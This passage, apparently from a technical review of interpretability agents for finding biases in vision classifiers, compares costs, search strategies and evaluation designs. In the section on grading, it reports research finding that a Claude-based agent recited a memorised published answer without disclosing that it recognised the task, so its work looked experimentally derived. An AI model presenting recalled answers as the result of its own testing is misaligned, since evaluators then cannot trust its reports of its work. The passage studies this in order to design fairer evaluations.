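| Repeatability | Conclusions may differ between runs; not measured for MAIA or SAIA | Fairly high with the same photographs and settings | Fixed steps; large samples limit the effect of random images |
| Cost | About $0.65 to $1.16 per unit for MAIA, about $3 for ten rounds of SAIA | Mostly processing each photograph once, then reading the results | Mostly generating images, sometimes more than a million |

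Each round of SAIA takes 10 to 20 minutes, so ten rounds take about 1.7 to 3.3 hours. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, which would cost $0.60 to $1.20 if every round costs the same. Running ten rounds on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would cost about $3,000 and take 1,700 to 3,300 hours, though many runs could go in parallel. A company could afford this, but it may yield only one explanation per class.

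Deciding where an agent should look before running it saves money. Having an agent name thousands of concepts would cost too much, so *AnyBottle* first selects the few dozen that the classifier needs. Rott Shaham and colleagues similarly reduced 512 units to 50 before running MAIA. At $0.65 per unit, this lowers the cost from about $333 to $33.

To look for biases, a slice discovery method such as Domino or HiBug2 could search all the labelled photographs for groups with many errors, and an agent could then change one thing at a time to find out why the classifier fails on them. This would make up for the agent's narrow coverage, though it would still miss failures that don't appear in the photographs.

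### When choosing each experiment pays

Choosing experiments one at a time saves work if early results can rule out many possibilities. Suppose a classifier relies on one of 64 possible cues, which come in eight kinds, such as background, lighting and camera angle, with eight values each. A fixed script would test all 64. An agent could first vary each kind to see whether the score changes, which takes eight experiments, and then test the eight values of the kind that matters, for a total of 16.

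However, an early mistake can ruin the search. If the agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong kind after the first eight experiments, it will waste the other eight in a tenth of its runs. A fixed script doesn't have this problem because it tests everything.

The saving may also be small in practice. Judging by Zaigrajew and colleagues' timings, SDXL takes about 8 seconds per image. At 20 images per experiment, the fixed script would need about three hours to generate 1,280 images, while the agent would need about 45 minutes to generate 320, plus the time and cost of the language model. The script can also run all its experiments in parallel. When someone can list the possible cues and images are quick to generate, testing every cue is usually the better choice.

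Some failures appear only when several attributes are combined. Metzen and colleagues found one in which a classifier mistook orange minivans for snowplows. An agent that changed one attribute at a time would have missed it, but their method, PromptAttack, found it because it tests combinations whether or not earlier results look promising.

The best case for an agent is a cue that nobody thought to list. LINE provides a little evidence for this. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared its final descriptions with the best concept on the initial scoreboard, before the language model had proposed anything. These are the average correlations with the units' activations:

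| Network | Training images | Best initial concept | After LINE's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.026 | 0.036 |

The search helped most on the two networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. LINE's initial concepts are ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects and animals, so they probably fit these two networks less well. On the other four networks, the search changed the score little, lowering it slightly on three. All these differences are small compared with the variation between units, so the pattern is only suggestive.

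The search can also get stuck on one concept. One unit's highest-scoring initial concept was "pool table", followed by "dumbbell". LINE soon proposed "weightlifting", which scored much higher, and then mostly tried variations such as "weight bar" and "heavy bar". Zaigrajew and colleagues note that this left unexplored other things the unit may respond to. A search that always follows the highest score can miss biases, because the strongest response often comes from the object itself and the spurious cue may rank second.

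An agent can also react when something goes wrong, as SAIA did when its image generator ignored the prompts. A script only catches the problems its programmer expected. In experiments by Li, Cai and colleagues, the weight-editing agent did far better than a script on new kinds of fault.

### How to grade an agent

Graders can overestimate an agent if it already knows the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found this and other problems in their own evaluation of an agent (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026), though their experiments were on language models, not vision models. Three of the researchers, Rott Shaham, Torralba and Andreas, also worked on MAIA.

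The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain circuits, groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task together. One task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already published explanations of six circuits, and GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched them. The agent ran about 14 tests per component and seemed competitive with the human experts.

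A simpler system did about as well as the agent. It gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Haklay and colleagues think the agent's ability to test and refine its ideas is still an advantage, but that the evaluation doesn't measure this because only the final answer is graded.

The researchers then found that Claude could recite the published analysis of the Mary and John circuit, including which components it contained, without running any tests. This was hard to notice from its work because Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly used its own wording, and didn't get a perfect score. For another circuit, Claude could roughly guess how the model solved the task, though there was no evidence that it had memorised the answer.

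To check whether the agent used its results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with a randomly shuffled version:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so it was not relying on memory alone. Accuracy hardly changed at lower values, where the agent may have recovered the pattern from the noisy results or filled the gaps from memory.

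The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. One paper describes a component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 new texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published description would have lost points for a reasonable conclusion.

Results varied between runs. In one test, Haklay and colleagues scored how well the agent grouped interchangeable components, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a circuit that predicts acronyms, the human experts' grouping scored 0.16. The agent averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and its best run reached 0.30. A single run could therefore have made the agent look much better or much worse than the experts.

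### Which of these problems affect vision

Memorisation is probably a minor problem for MAIA's tests on random units, because few published papers describe any particular unit of ResNet-152. It is a much bigger problem for well-known biases. A language model whose training data included descriptions of Waterbirds can predict that a classifier trained on that dataset relies on the background, and it can likewise predict that a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows. An agent's correct answers in these cases may therefore not depend on its experiments at all.

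An agent can guess a classifier's bias even when the test model is new. SAIA partly addresses this by including detectors with reversed gender and age pairings. Another simple check would be to shuffle the detectors' scores so that they have no relation to the images. If SAIA still reported that a tie detector favours men, that conclusion would have come from the language model.

The known answer can be incomplete in vision too. Li and colleagues planted their biases in detectors built on Grounding DINO, which may have preferences of its own. For example, a bird detector with a planted preference for beaches might already give higher scores to birds in flight. An agent that reported the preference for birds in flight would be right, but a judge comparing its description with the planted bias would mark it wrong. The predictiveness score is fairer here because it tests the description against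 the detector's behavior.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would run all the methods on the same classifiers. Some should be widely used pretrained networks with whatever biases they already have. Others should have a planted bias, created by training on data in which a cue predicts one class. Pairing classes and cues at random would prevent a language model from using memory or stereotypes to identify the planted bias. With 20 equally likely cues, a model that only guessed would be right 5% of the time. The designers would then have to confirm that each of these classifiers had learned to rely on its cue, by changing the cue in the same image.

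The test also needs controls without a planted bias, as in the weight-editing experiments, and each method must be able to report that it found nothing. A classifier trained on balanced data may still rely on a cue that nobody balanced, so the judges should check any bias reported on a control before counting it as a false alarm.

Besides MAIA or SAIA, a slice discovery method and a generated-image pipeline, the comparison should include:

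- a language model that knows only the class name and guesses the bias;
- a language model that receives a fixed set of results and answers in one pass;
- a script that tests a fixed list of cues with the agent's own image tools;
- the agent with shuffled scores.

All the methods should get the same labelled photographs and the same budget for fees, computing and human work. Those that need a language model or image generator should use the same one. If an expert spends an hour listing possible cues for PromptAttack, that hour counts toward its budget. Each method should submit only its three most important findings per classifier, because otherwise one that returns thousands of slices could succeed just by submitting so many.

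The test would need about 90 biased classifiers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that finds 70% of the planted biases from one that finds 50%. It would need fewer if the methods tend to succeed on the same classifiers. If a method raised no false alarms on 60 truly unbiased controls, we could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was at most about 5%. Running SAIA five times on each of these 150 classifiers, with ten rounds per run, would cost about $2,250. Repeated runs would also help meet recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite these calls in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

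The judges should test each finding on new photographs without knowing which method reported it. They should also apply a standard repair method using the findings and then measure worst-group accuracy, since a description may predict errors well but not help fix them.

The photographs would probably cost more than the agents. Confirming that accuracy falls from 90% to 70% takes about 60 photographs with the cue and 60 without it, so 500 findings would require 60,000. There may not be enough suitable photographs for some findings, a problem Johnson and colleagues had even with common objects. Edited images could help decide which findings are worth the effort, if a person checks the edits.
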